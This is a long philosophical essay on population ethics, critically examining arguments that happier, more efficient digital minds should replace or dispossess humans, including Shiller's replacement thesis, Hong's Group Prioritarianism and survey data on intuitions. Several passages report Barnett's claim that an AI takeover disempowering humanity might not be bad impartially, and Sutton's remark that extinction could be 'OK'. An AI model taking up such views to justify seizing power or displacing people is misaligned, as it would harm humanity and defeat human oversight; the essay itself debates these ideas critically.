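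According to the Artificial Replacement Thesis, once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race so that the available resources can go to creating and sustaining these creatures. In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis as about equally plausible. Under that thesis, we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, partly because wild animals suffer so much.

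Shiller's proposal is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He does not defend forcing replacement on people who oppose it, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, or a single generation could have only artificial children. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He is deliberately vague about how strong the "should" is, and neither affirms nor denies that we have an obligation. He also allows that people may have a right to human children, and says that humanity might do nothing wrong by choosing to continue.

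Shiller's case is very different from Nozick's utility monster. Nozick's example involves sacrificing existing people, which his side constraints forbid. Shiller's creatures take nothing from anyone without consent, so a firm believer in side constraints could accept his conclusion. Shiller also doesn't rely on the utilitarian duty to produce the best outcome, since both of his principles directly concern what we should do and limit what we have to give up. His argument therefore doesn't support taking property from living humans or crowding them out of a basic income.

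How well the principle protects living people depends on what "comparatively low cost to ourselves" means. Suppose replacement would take 10 units of welfare from each of 8 billion humans, or 80 billion in total. Suppose also that in each of 1,000 generations, 10 billion artificial creatures would each have 100 units more than the humans who would otherwise have lived. The gain would be a million billion units, and the living humans' loss would be less than 0.01% of that. Even if they lost 100 units each, the loss would be less than 0.1% of the gain. If "comparatively low" means low compared with the benefit, the principle would therefore allow us to make living people destitute.

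Shiller evidently means something stricter, because he says that extinction must be possible "in relative comfort", but it is less clear that replacement would meet this condition. He points out that the last humans need not be lonely or in despair, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Still, many people want human children and grandchildren. Others spend their lives restoring a forest or keeping a language alive, partly because they expect later generations of humans to walk in the forest or speak the language. Replacement would require little sacrifice from people who don't mind losing these things, but if most people do mind, it will either require a substantial one or not happen, since they remain free to have children.

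### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller considers three reasons for keeping humans. The first is that our imperfections make our lives better, since achievement may require obstacles and a real chance of failure. He agrees, but says it would be remarkable if humans happened to have the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If some weaknesses do improve a life, we could build them into artificial creatures, who could be mortal, gamble, or spend years failing to find love because of their insecurities. This reply seems successful, at least if we grant his assumption that we can design minds as we like.

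The next suggestion is to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects that building good minds from scratch will be easier than repairing ours, because human traits result from complicated interactions between genes and environment, but this is a guess about technology. His more important reply is that even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of space. This counts against improving people through medicine, but less against moving existing people onto computer hardware. Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) describes a "benign" extinction in which the human species disappears but its members live on as a new, posthuman one. Whether people could survive such a change is a disputed question about personal identity, but if they could, they might need no more resources than other digital minds.

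Finally, humans might be worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be much more varied than humans, who all have roughly the same body and psychology. Humans have also destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and an artificial population might let much of the Earth return to its natural state. He adds that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to make the world more diverse. If the human species has value, he says, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

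The last two replies are hard to reconcile. If it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity, it is unfair to create the humans in the small communities. It is also unclear who would be treated unfairly, since Shiller himself says that anyone who has a life worth living and exists because of our choice has benefited from it, and this would include a human child in one of those communities. The offer to keep a few humans also means that his proposal need not involve extinction, although artificial creatures would still replace most of the people who would otherwise have lived.

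### A reductio with three exits

Shiller recognises that his assumptions will seem more contentious once readers see what they imply. He says his argument may be read as a reductio of those assumptions, and he names three points at which a sceptic might reject it.

A sceptic might deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing. Erler doubts that a world of successors without experiences would have much value. He suspects that few people would want extra years of life in a condition like sleepwalking, even if they wrote great books during them. But doubts about machine consciousness don't address the moral question. Someone who objects strongly to replacement and relies only on these doubts would have to reconsider if they went away.

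One could also hold that something about humans is irreplaceable. Shiller thinks the obvious candidate is naturalness, which artificial creatures lack by definition, but he considers it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. *Eigenism* (2026) instead makes moral weight depend on connected well-being, so that individuals count most when they bring something irreplaceable to their community. This gives humans a reason not to replace themselves with strangers, but the reason is weaker once digital minds have lived among us for generations and have connections of their own.

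The remaining way to avoid the result is to say that we owe future generations very little. Shiller notes that some philosophers have defended versions of this view in response to the non-identity problem, but he considers it extreme and says it has few adherents. He makes the choice look starker than it is. Someone who thinks pollution is wrong because of the claims of future people can think we owe them a great deal, including a habitable planet and decent institutions, without thinking we should choose whichever future beings would be happiest.

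Shiller does not accept attachment to our own species as a reason to reject the conclusion. He finds it understandable but compares it to favouring one's own race or sex, and asks readers to set it aside when judging the argument. People who regard loyalty to humanity as a legitimate reason will think he has excluded their main objection.

### Other arguments for replacement

The philosopher Eric Dietrich reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier for different reasons. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich (2007) argues that humans are too immoral to deserve to continue. He blames evolution for much of our worst behaviour, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, and doubts that education can cure it. We are also causing a mass extinction of other species. He thinks that art and science used to justify our existence despite this, but that intelligent machines could carry them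 on. He concludes that we should build machines with the better parts of human nature and then "exit, stage left", though he doesn't explain how the exit would take place.

Dietrich defends replacement outright, and his argument doesn't depend on super-beneficiaries. It would apply even if the machines got no more welfare from a unit of electricity than we do, provided that they behaved better. He discusses the objection that machines brought up on a complete scientific picture of the world would feel no wonder and so create no art or science. He answers that unsolved philosophical problems, such as why consciousness is so hard to explain, would give them plenty to wonder at. A more serious difficulty is that most of his evidence concerns human wrongdoing, which is a reason to restrain or reform people. To justify extinction, he has to assume that neither education nor the machines could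 get humans to behave tolerably.

Erler mentions two earlier proponents, the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994, who suggested that replacement by artificial successors could be desirable. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) also want artificial successors, but only as a fallback in case a catastrophe such as a pandemic is about to end humanity anyway. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. Jeff Sebo, who writes on the ethics of animals and AI, accepts only part of the dispossession result.

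Bostrom discussed a case much closer to Nozick's in his book *Superintelligence*, as Olle Häggström (2021) notes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. If pleasure is all that matters and morality is objective, a superintelligent AI acting morally would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom does not endorse this outcome, and suggests a compromise that spares humans and still leaves a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

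Some people welcome artificial successors for reasons largely unrelated to welfare. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies, distinguishes utilitarians from "accelerationists", who want more intelligence, complexity and use of energy. It quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction would be "OK" if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Accelerationists might be satisfied with brilliant machines that feel nothing, so their support for replacement isn't support for Shiller's argument. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the utilitarians it names would endorse human extinction, so it is poor evidence that many people accept the result on grounds of welfare.

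### Does the survival of the species matter in itself?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI policy, argues against making the survival of the human species our first priority. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he examines a common argument among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. According to this argument, an existential catastrophe would destroy almost all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth more than faster progress. On this view, we should delay AI because it might cause such a catastrophe.

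Barnett replies by comparing AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization behind, whereas AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity could build their own, which might contain enormous amounts of welfare. Someone who cares impartially about total welfare therefore can't conclude that an AI takeover would be as bad as the asteroid without a further premise, such as that the AI systems would not be conscious or would have worse values. Barnett says that people rarely defend such premises, and he suspects that many rely on an unstated preference for their own species.

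He also compares a transition to AI with the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone alive today will die, and people who don't yet exist will run the world. We don't regard this as a catastrophe, and he asks why it should be one if the newcomers are artificial. One answer is that parents bring up the next generation and pass on much of what they care about. Shiller's artificial progeny could have a similar relationship to us, but machines that seized power would not.

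Barnett defends impartiality between species and the claim that humanity's survival has no overriding importance apart from the interests of individuals. These views remove one objection to peaceful replacement, but they don't imply that we should bring it about, and he doesn't recommend that anyone hand over their resources. He thinks it would be a disaster for the people alive at the time if AI killed them, and he would support delay if the probability of this were high. But he also thinks that advanced AI could cure diseases and extend lives, so delaying it would lead to the deaths of many people now alive.

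Barnett's argument is weakest on how good an AI civilization would be. When a commenter objected that he had given no evidence that it would be as valuable as a human one, he answered that it could be much better or much worse and that we should suspend judgment. But if we know that little and the change would be irreversible, we have a reason to learn more before making it. He could still reply that people would die because of the delay, but that concerns people alive now, not the value of what would follow them.

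### The successor parameter

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the choice between humans and their successors as a single number. They are economists studying what happens when AI agents can do more work than people can check. Some of the unchecked work will fail to serve human purposes while still consuming resources, and they write *X* for the amount of it. If *C* is human consumption, total welfare over time is

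W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

*U* is the welfare that humans get from consumption, *V* is the welfare that AI systems get from *X*, and *r* is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. The "identity parameter" λ lies between 0 and 1. On the "parasite view", λ is 0 and the AI systems' activity is pure waste. On the "successor view", λ is 1 because the AI systems are our evolutionary descendants and their consumption is an inheritance. Human consumption may then fall to zero if *V* is high enough to compensate.

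Catalini and colleagues present these as the two main options, but values of λ in between, which give AI welfare a fraction of the weight of human welfare, can also favour dispossession. If a society can have either 100 units of human welfare and no AI welfare, or no human welfare and 400 units of AI welfare, then without discounting the second option scores higher whenever λ is above 0.25. If the AI systems could have 100,000 units, λ would only need to exceed 0.001. A person who gave AI welfare one five-hundredth of the weight of human welfare would still have to accept the loss of everything humans consume. When a formula adds the two kinds of welfare together, moderately favouring humans does not protect them if digital minds are efficient enough.

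The parameter also combines two questions that philosophers would want to separate, whether AI systems have welfare and whether we should regard them as our descendants. An impartial person would give a digital mind's welfare full weight whether or not it descended from us, just as she would for a stranger's child. Calling AI systems our descendants also doesn't give them welfare. If they feel nothing and nothing can be good or bad for them, *V* is zero and λ makes no difference.

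Catalini and colleagues model the successor view without defending it. They favour augmenting human abilities so that people can keep checking what AI agents do, which they think might make it unnecessary to choose a value for λ.

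## Can the intuition against the result be trusted?

Shiller asks readers to set aside their attachment to humanity before judging his argument for replacement. Critics of dispossession will be reluctant to do so if this also means giving up their conviction that humans should not lose everything, because their reductio is only as strong as that conviction. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the premises are jointly true and 60% confident that humans should keep their resources. The premises imply that humans should not keep them, so the two figures can't consistently add up to more than 100%, and she has to lower at least one. If her judgment about humans comes from bias or a failure of imagination, she should lower her confidence in that judgment.

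### Imagining the monster

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, argues that Nozick's monster is not a good objection to totalism because we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot imagine. Giving one being all of humanity's resources would produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times more worth living than anyone else's, and we cannot imagine such a life even dimly.

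Some objections to the sacrifice don't require imagining the monster's life. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill a person for another's pleasure doesn't need to know how great the pleasure would be. Parfit's reply is more of a problem for people who judge that the *outcome* would be worse, since they are comparing our losses with a gain they can't picture. But totalists can't picture the gain either. They believe it would outweigh everyone else's losses because their theory implies that it would, so they can't cite the case as independent support for the theory.

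Parfit himself describes another utility monster that we can imagine, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain only "muzak and potatoes". The extra happiness comes from the number of lives, so we only have to imagine one drab life and then suppose that there are very many like it. Digital minds could be a monster of this kind. In the earlier example, $10,000 kept either one human or 100 digital minds contented for a year, and a contented year is easy to imagine.

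One might reply that people can't imagine very large numbers either, and so fail to see how much value billions of modest lives could contain. Parfit (2016) agrees that large numbers sometimes mislead us, since many people underestimate what natural selection can achieve in millions of years, but he denies that this is why most of us reject the Repugnant Conclusion. In any case, the explanation doesn't cover a reader who objects to letting one woman starve so that 100 digital minds can have a pleasant year, because 100 is small enough to imagine.

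### The monster that suffers

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) tries to weaken the intuition by changing the utility monster's starting point. He sets aside the objections that utilitarianism demands too much and that it allows harming some people to benefit others, because both arise even without a monster. He thinks the distinctive objection is that it seems absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

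Chappell first explains why Nozick's monster is so hard to make sense of. Suppose you could have 50 more good years for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 100 good years and instant death. If every good year were worth the same, the two options would be equally good, but taking the gamble seems irrational. Chappell suggests that much of the value of a life comes from central projects that people can complete in a normal lifespan, so further years add little. If he is right, a digital mind that runs thousands of times faster than a human one may gain little from most of its extra time. Copies of a digital mind would avoid this limit, because each could have its own projects.

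Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. Chappell therefore imagines a Negative Utility Monster, an unkillable being that has suffered immensely at every moment of an extremely long life. We have a large pile of unowned resources, each of which could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of agony. Utilitarianism implies that the monster should get all of them, and Chappell finds this very plausible. He doesn't test the judgment on anyone else, but many readers will probably share it. This suggests that it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

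*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* similarly argues that because the conclusion doesn't seem repugnant in some instances, there is nothing repugnant about the conclusion as such. This type of argument can show that a critic has misidentified what is wrong with a case, but not that nothing is wrong with it. Utilitarianism implies that we should give everything to a sufficiently efficient being whether it is in agony or in bliss, and this could be right for a being in agony but wrong for one in bliss.

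Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's case seems worse than his own. One is that readers of Nozick picture an already happy creature that becomes only a little happier by eating everyone. Feeding humanity to that creature would reduce total welfare, so utilitarians would object too. The other is that people have prioritarian intuitions and care more about a benefit when the recipient is badly off. Chappell's suffering monster is worse off than anyone else, while Nozick's may be doing very well.

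If the second explanation is right, the case of the suffering monster gives little support to transferring resources to happy digital minds. Chappell discusses an example, suggested by a referee, that comes closer to testing efficiency alone. The monster's welfare is −220, and nine other individuals are at −200. Each of ten resources would raise the monster's welfare by 2 or anyone else's by 1. Giving all ten to the monster brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each individual leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell would give them all to the monster, because it has the greater need and benefits more, but he acknowledges that some people would prefer to share them equally. Because all ten individuals are almost equally badly off, the utilitarian answer is less compelling than in the original case.

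Prioritarianism protects humans from some kinds of monster but not others. Suppose again that we add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. Lowering a human's welfare from 1 to 0 reduces the sum by 1. If a digital mind at 10,000 gains 100 units as a result, its contribution rises only from 100 to about 100.5, so the transfer makes things worse. But prioritarians must still accept Beneficent Replacement, so someone who objects to the monster on prioritarian grounds needs another reason to object to replacement by copies.

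### Judges with something to lose

Humans have a stake in whether they lose everything to digital minds, which is a reason to distrust their intuition that they should not.

But people with a stake in a question can still be right about it, as enslaved people were when they demanded abolition. They do have reason to check their judgment against that of someone without a stake, which is difficult here because digital minds would have one too. Self-interest also can't explain all opposition to the result. Peaceful replacement 500 years from now would take nothing from anyone alive today, yet many people would be sorry to think that it will happen. Loyalty to humanity may explain this better, and some philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, deny that such loyalty is a mere prejudice.

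One way to remove self-interest is to ask what someone would choose if she didn't know whether she would be a human or a digital mind. With 8 billion humans and 792 billion digital minds, as in the basic-income example, she would have a 1% chance of being human. She would favour the digital minds if she wanted the highest expected welfare, but would insist that nobody starve if she mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Rawls, who made this kind of choice famous, thought people making it should be cautious in roughly the second way. An unbiased person could therefore accept or reject the dispossession, depending on how one should treat risk. The test helps even less with replacement, because her decision then determines who will exist.

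Chappell also considers a version of his example in which people already own the resources that would relieve the monster's suffering, and will die if they give them up. To keep future generations out of it, he adds that humanity will collapse in a few years anyway. He grants that it is much less obvious in this case that everyone should sacrifice themselves, but he still finds the utilitarian answer defensible. He says critics may suffer from status-quo bias, because they favour people who merely happen to start out with what the monster needs.

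Reversing the starting positions can help detect this bias. Suppose digital minds own everything, and a group of humans arrives with nothing. Someone who thinks the digital minds may keep it all is at least consistent if she also thinks humans may keep what they own, though digital minds could use her principle against us. Someone who thinks everyone is entitled to enough to live on will want the owners to share in both cases. Only someone who expects digital minds to share with humans, but not humans to share with digital minds, is clearly favouring humans.

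People's past confidence in other privileges is a further reason to doubt the intuition. In the nineteenth century, many men were certain that women should not vote, and many white people were certain of their right to rule over others. These cases suggest that certainty that one's own group deserves more is poor evidence that it does. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) investigate whether people put humans before animals because of perceived differences in mental capacity or merely because humans are their own species. They point out that the case for putting humans first may be weaker if people do so because of factors that philosophers consider morally irrelevant.

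However, the history supports equality better than it supports dispossession. Women who campaigned for the vote didn't ask men to give up theirs. Defenders of male privilege also tended to rely on false claims about women's abilities. A critic of dispossession can grant that digital minds think and feel as well as we do, or better, and still object to losing everything. The comparison is more troubling in the case of crowding out, where the digital minds ask only for equal treatment.

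### What people think about populations

Philosophers mostly consult their own intuitions about such cases. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked ordinary Americans questions about populations in nine online studies. The abstract reports 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the nine studies add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

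Three of the studies concerned happiness and suffering. Participants said what percentage of people in a world of 1,000 would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%. When both were mild and described as equally intense, the average was 62%, though the most common answer was 51%.

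Two studies asked participants whether adding a person would make a world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people in a neutral state scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, compared with 4.74 for a world that already had 10 billion people. So participants didn't share the intuition behind many person-affecting views that creating a happy being is morally neutral. This helps defenders of replacement, most of whose arguments count the newcomers' happiness as a gain.

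The remaining four studies compared average and total welfare. When everyone was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion. When the totals were equal, they clearly preferred fewer, happier people, such as 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 over 6,000 people at 40. In another study, participants compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with various larger civilizations that were less happy on average. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilization was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better).

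| Larger civilization | Its total happiness, compared with the smaller one's | Average answer from gut reaction | Average answer after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times as much | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times as much | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times as much | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times as much | 2.87 | 3.49 |
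| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times as much | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved participants' answers toward totalism, which may encourage totalists. But even after reflection, participants on average preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion people at 50. Caviola and colleagues also stress that their findings are descriptive and don't show that totalism is the more rational view.

The last study resembles the first step of the argument from adding digital minds and then levelling. Participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with a civilization containing those 1,000 people and another 1,000 at 10, who lived too far away to ever meet them. They tended to prefer the smaller civilization, with answers averaging 2.71 from gut reaction and 3.39 after reflection. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good for new people to exist if they are happy but less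 happy than average, participants tended to say yes. People may therefore accept the addition when asked about it directly, but reject it when they compare the two whole populations.

In a reversed version with extreme suffering, participants tended to think it better to add 1,000 people at −90 to a population of 1,000 people at −100, because this raised the average. Hardly any philosopher would agree. Caviola and colleagues take such answers as a reason to be cautious about drawing moral conclusions directly from lay intuitions, and the same caution should apply to answers that totalists like.

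The studies can't show that participants would prefer a world of numerous, very happy digital minds to a human world. Those who cared about both average and total happiness might be expected to, since both would be higher. But every population in the studies consisted of people, and nobody had to give up anything or make way for anyone. Participants also judged which outcomes were better, not what anyone should do. In preliminary studies, they required a higher proportion of happiness when asked whether they would press a button to create a population than when asked only about its value.

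When participants were asked for the ideal size of a civilization in which everyone was unhappy, their median answer was 100, although zero would seem the obvious choice. Caviola and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that participants may have valued humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people directly whether happier artificial beings should replace humans. *World-making for a future with sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed what the US public expects of a future with sentient AI, not what it would approve of. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes a little closer. AI researchers imagined that they worked for a company and had come to believe its largest model had subjective experience, then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2. The average was 0.52 when the question didn't mention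 safeguards, 0.54 when there were safeguards and −0.60 when there were none. Someone could support such a project without wanting the model to replace humans.

A direct study could describe the same peaceful replacement to two groups, changing only whether the happier newcomers are digital minds or unrelated humans. If people objected only to the digital minds, the cause would be their attachment to humans or their doubts about machines. If they objected equally to both, they might dislike replacement itself.

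### Discrediting both sides

Caviola and colleagues mention debunking as a way to deal with conflicting intuitions, which means finding out which psychological processes produce each intuition and discounting the intuitions that come from unreliable processes. The preference for a high average is an obvious candidate, because comparing averages of 100 and 50 takes one step, whereas comparing totals requires multiplication. In the study with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. But the preference remained when Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who had made a mistake, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

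The intuitions behind totalism can be challenged in the same way. Participants required almost the same proportion of happiness within a single life as across a population, about 75%. Caviola and colleagues think this suggests that the same mechanisms produce both judgments. A critic could argue that adding up different people's welfare seems natural only because we treat a population as one large person, for whom a good afternoon can make up for a bad morning. The evidence does not fit this argument neatly, since Caviola and colleagues expect that thinking of a population as a single life would make people focus on the average.

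Evolutionary explanations also apply to both sides. Our ancestors probably did better if they favoured their own group, so a totalist may dismiss loyalty to humans as a product of natural selection. But natural selection also made us enjoy pleasure and dislike pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits a judgment, it also discredits the judgment that pleasure is good, which the case for creating blissful digital minds depends on. A totalist can answer that we know pleasure is good from feeling it, whereas we don't know from any experience that our species matters. This seems a fair reply about pleasure, but it doesn't support the further claim that we should add up everyone's pleasures and prefer the largest sum, because nobody experiences the sum.

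A critic who wants to discredit only the intuition against dispossession would therefore need to show that it has a fault its rivals lack. Self-interest is the best candidate, since adding up welfare doesn't obviously favour the person doing it.

### When is a fixed point legitimate?

Someone who still trusts the intuition may hold it fixed and look for a theory that fits it. Hong does this with Nozick's case. He assumes that it would be wrong to sacrifice all of humanity to the monster, even if this increased total well-being, and then asks what theory of value could be consistent with that judgment.

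Rejecting a moral theory because it implies something that seems very bad is not improper in general. Parfit does this in a footnote about negative utilitarianism, which he describes as the view that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters. On this view, painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best, because nothing could then suffer. Parfit says that pointing out that we can't do this would not defend the view, and that he should reject it if he firmly believed the outcome would be very bad. Few people would accuse him of bias, even though he would die too.

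Treating a moral judgment as a fixed point becomes special pleading when someone protects it from objections that she would accept against other people's judgments. If Hong may hold fixed the judgment that humanity should not be sacrificed, a totalist may do the same with the judgment that more happiness is always better. Each can then build a consistent theory, but neither has given the other a reason to change her view. Rawls's fixed points were provisional for this reason. A philosopher who uses one should be able to say what would make her give it up, such as good evidence that she believes it only because she is human.

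It also helps if the resulting theory has independent support. Hong supports his theory with cases that don't involve digital minds, such as reparations for past oppression and the preservation of polar bears, where how a whole group fares seems to matter. This is legitimate because people can assess those cases without thinking about their own survival. But at one point he favours a controversial principle on the grounds that it serves humanity's interests. That is a reason to want the principle to be true, and anyone who doubts that humanity's interests should come first can ignore that reason.

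Hong's fixed point is also narrower than the conclusion he wants. Sacrificing all of humanity to a monster involves killing living people, and Beneficent Replacement doesn't, so being sure that the sacrifice is wrong doesn't establish that replacement is. To reject replacement as well, Hong needs either a second fixed point, about which people are much less certain, or an argument that whatever makes the sacrifice wrong also makes peaceful replacement worse.

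## Can a theory of value be revised to keep humans?

Someone who thinks peaceful replacement would make the world worse needs a theory of value that ranks a world without humans below a world with them. The best-known theories, including totalism, averagism, prioritarianism and any critical-level view with a tolerable critical level, instead imply Beneficent Replacement, the principle that replacing one happy human with ten far happier digital minds makes a population better. There are several ways to deny this principle, but most protect humans less than one might hope, and those that protect humans well have odd consequences elsewhere.

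### Better for whom?

Strong person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better or worse only if someone is better or worse off in it. They reject Beneficent Replacement because the swap benefits nobody. Hong assumes here that having a good life is not better, worse, or equally good for someone compared with never existing.

Neither population is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either, so they must be incomparable. Let All Human be a population of 100 humans, and let Mixed contain 99 of those humans and ten digital minds, one of whom Hong calls "Super Siri". Mixed Plus is the same as Mixed except that Super Siri has 100 times as much welfare. It is better than Mixed, because it is better for Super Siri and worse for nobody. If Mixed were exactly as good as All Human, Mixed Plus would therefore be better than All Human too. But a strong view implies that it is not, because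 nobody is better off in Mixed Plus than in All Human, where Super Siri doesn't exist. Mixed and All Human therefore can't be equally good.

Hong concludes that any two populations with different members are incomparable, but his argument supports this only when everyone who exists in both populations fares equally well in each. He grants in a footnote that, on the strong views he describes, adding a person can be an improvement if everyone else also becomes better off. He contrasts these views with that of the philosopher Ralf Bader, who holds that populations are comparable only if they are the same size. On Bader's view, replacing humans with ten times as many digital minds would not be an improvement, but replacing them one for one apparently could be, because a world of 8 billion blissful digital minds would be better than a world of 8 billion contented humans.

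A strong view also has an implausible implication in the non-identity problem. In Hong's version, exploiting the environment instead of conserving it raises present people's welfare from 100 to 110. The future people who then exist have a welfare of 50, while conservation would have led to different people with a welfare of 100. A strong view implies that exploiting isn't worse. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict view of this kind leaves us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and possibly a reason not to if doing so would leave us worse off.

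A weak person-affecting view avoids this by treating effects on particular people as only one of several things that matter. Conserving can then be better overall because it leads to higher total and average welfare. But replacing humans with digital minds also raises both, so it can be better for the same reason. Giving extra weight to people who already exist doesn't help, because they need not lose anything in a peaceful replacement.

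Neither form of the view implies that replacement is worse. Someone who sees no value in creating a happy digital mind must also see none in creating a happy human, so the view gives no reason to prefer human grandchildren.

The protection lapses once digital minds exist, but a person-affecting view would forbid creating ones that would later harm humans who are alive now. Creating digital minds would also change which people are born later, so Shulman and Bostrom think the view would not count crowding out a distant generation as a reason against creating them. Other, asymmetric person-affecting views treat the creation of miserable lives as bad without treating the creation of happy ones as good. Some of these still require the welfare of the future to be positive overall. If the future were going to contain a great deal of suffering, we might have to create blissful digital minds to make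 up for it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a further problem with incomparability for critical-range views. On these views, an extra life improves a population only if its welfare is above a certain range, and a life within the range makes the new population incomparable with the old one. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and a change gives existing people 5 more units of welfare but also adds someone whose life contains nothing good or bad. The extra life counts as anything from no loss to a loss of 10, so the change as a whole is not an improvement, despite the benefit to existing people. Bader's view similarly implies that a cure for every disease would not make the world better if it led to the birth of one extra child.

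### Giving priority to groups

Hong wants a theory on which losing humanity is worse but welfare is still the only thing that matters. His proposal, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to groups that have less welfare. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, or 500 in total, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one extra unit each, or 1,000 in total. Many people would save the bears even though the mall would add more welfare. Hong explains this by saying that welfare does more good when it goes to a badly off group, rather than by giving biodiversity value of its own.

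With humans and digital minds as the only groups, the value of an outcome is

O = g(welfare of digital minds) + g(welfare of humans)

where each group's welfare is the total for all its members. The function *g* is concave, which means that each further unit of welfare adds less value than the one before.

Suppose humans turn one per cent of the world's resources into 1 unit of welfare, and digital minds turn it into 1,000. If humans get *x* per cent and digital minds get *y* per cent, and *g* is the square root, the best division maximizes √(1000*y*) + √*x*, with *x* + *y* = 100. There, moving a little more to either group would make no difference to the total. This happens when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans get about 0.1% and digital minds about 99.9%.

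If *g* is the natural logarithm, humans get half. The logarithm of 1000*y* is the logarithm of 1000 plus the logarithm of *y*, so the greater efficiency of digital minds, however large, only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division.

Hong works out these two cases. The table also applies his formula to three functions he doesn't discuss, all of them increasing and concave.

| Function *g* | Best share for humans if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient | If they are 10,000 times as efficient |
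|---|---|---|
| Welfare to the power ¾ | One billionth | One trillionth |
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root | 9% | 4% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |
| −1 divided by welfare | 97% | 99% |

The share humans should have therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of *g*. A concave function could give them nearly everything or next to nothing. Hong uses the square root because it is simple, and the polar bear example doesn't show which function is correct. People who want humans to keep a large share will be tempted to pick a function that produces that result.

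The square root does little to protect humans. In the earlier sequence of 100 replacements, replacing even the last human raises the value of the outcome, from about 315.6 to 316.2, because the ideal number of humans is 0.1. In a world that could support 8 billion humans, replacement would stop improving the outcome when about 8 million were left. Replacing those 8 million would make the world worse, but only by about 0.05%. A small error in estimating the welfare of digital minds could easily outweigh that loss.

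The logarithm has the opposite problem, because it falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero. If human welfare could reach zero, no amount of welfare for digital minds would justify even a tiny risk of it.

Hong might reply that human welfare can't be zero, because he counts the welfare that past members of a group enjoyed. He uses this to support reparations. Two groups may be equally well off today, but the one that was oppressed has had less welfare over its history and so should have priority. He accepts that deciding whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else might require research into how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

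But counting the past could hurt humans, because they have a long past and a new group of digital minds would have none. In the earlier example with the square root and thousandfold efficiency, the best division gives living humans nothing if past humans have already had more welfare than living humans could get from 0.1% of the remaining resources. That threshold rises with the amount to be divided, so past human welfare would hardly matter in dividing the resources of many galaxies, but it could matter a great deal in dividing what the Earth produces in the next century.

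### Which groups count?

Group Prioritarianism needs a rule for dividing individuals into groups. If everyone is a group of one, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If humans and digital minds form one group, it becomes totalism or whichever theory one uses to measure the group's welfare. Either way, it implies Beneficent Replacement. Hong suggests that groups matter when belonging to them helps to explain large differences in welfare. Race and sex often meet this test, unlike the first letter of one's surname, and humans and super-beneficiaries clearly meet it. He adds that a group can also count without such a difference, as a linguistic minority might, so humans would still count if they lived among digital minds who were no happier than them.

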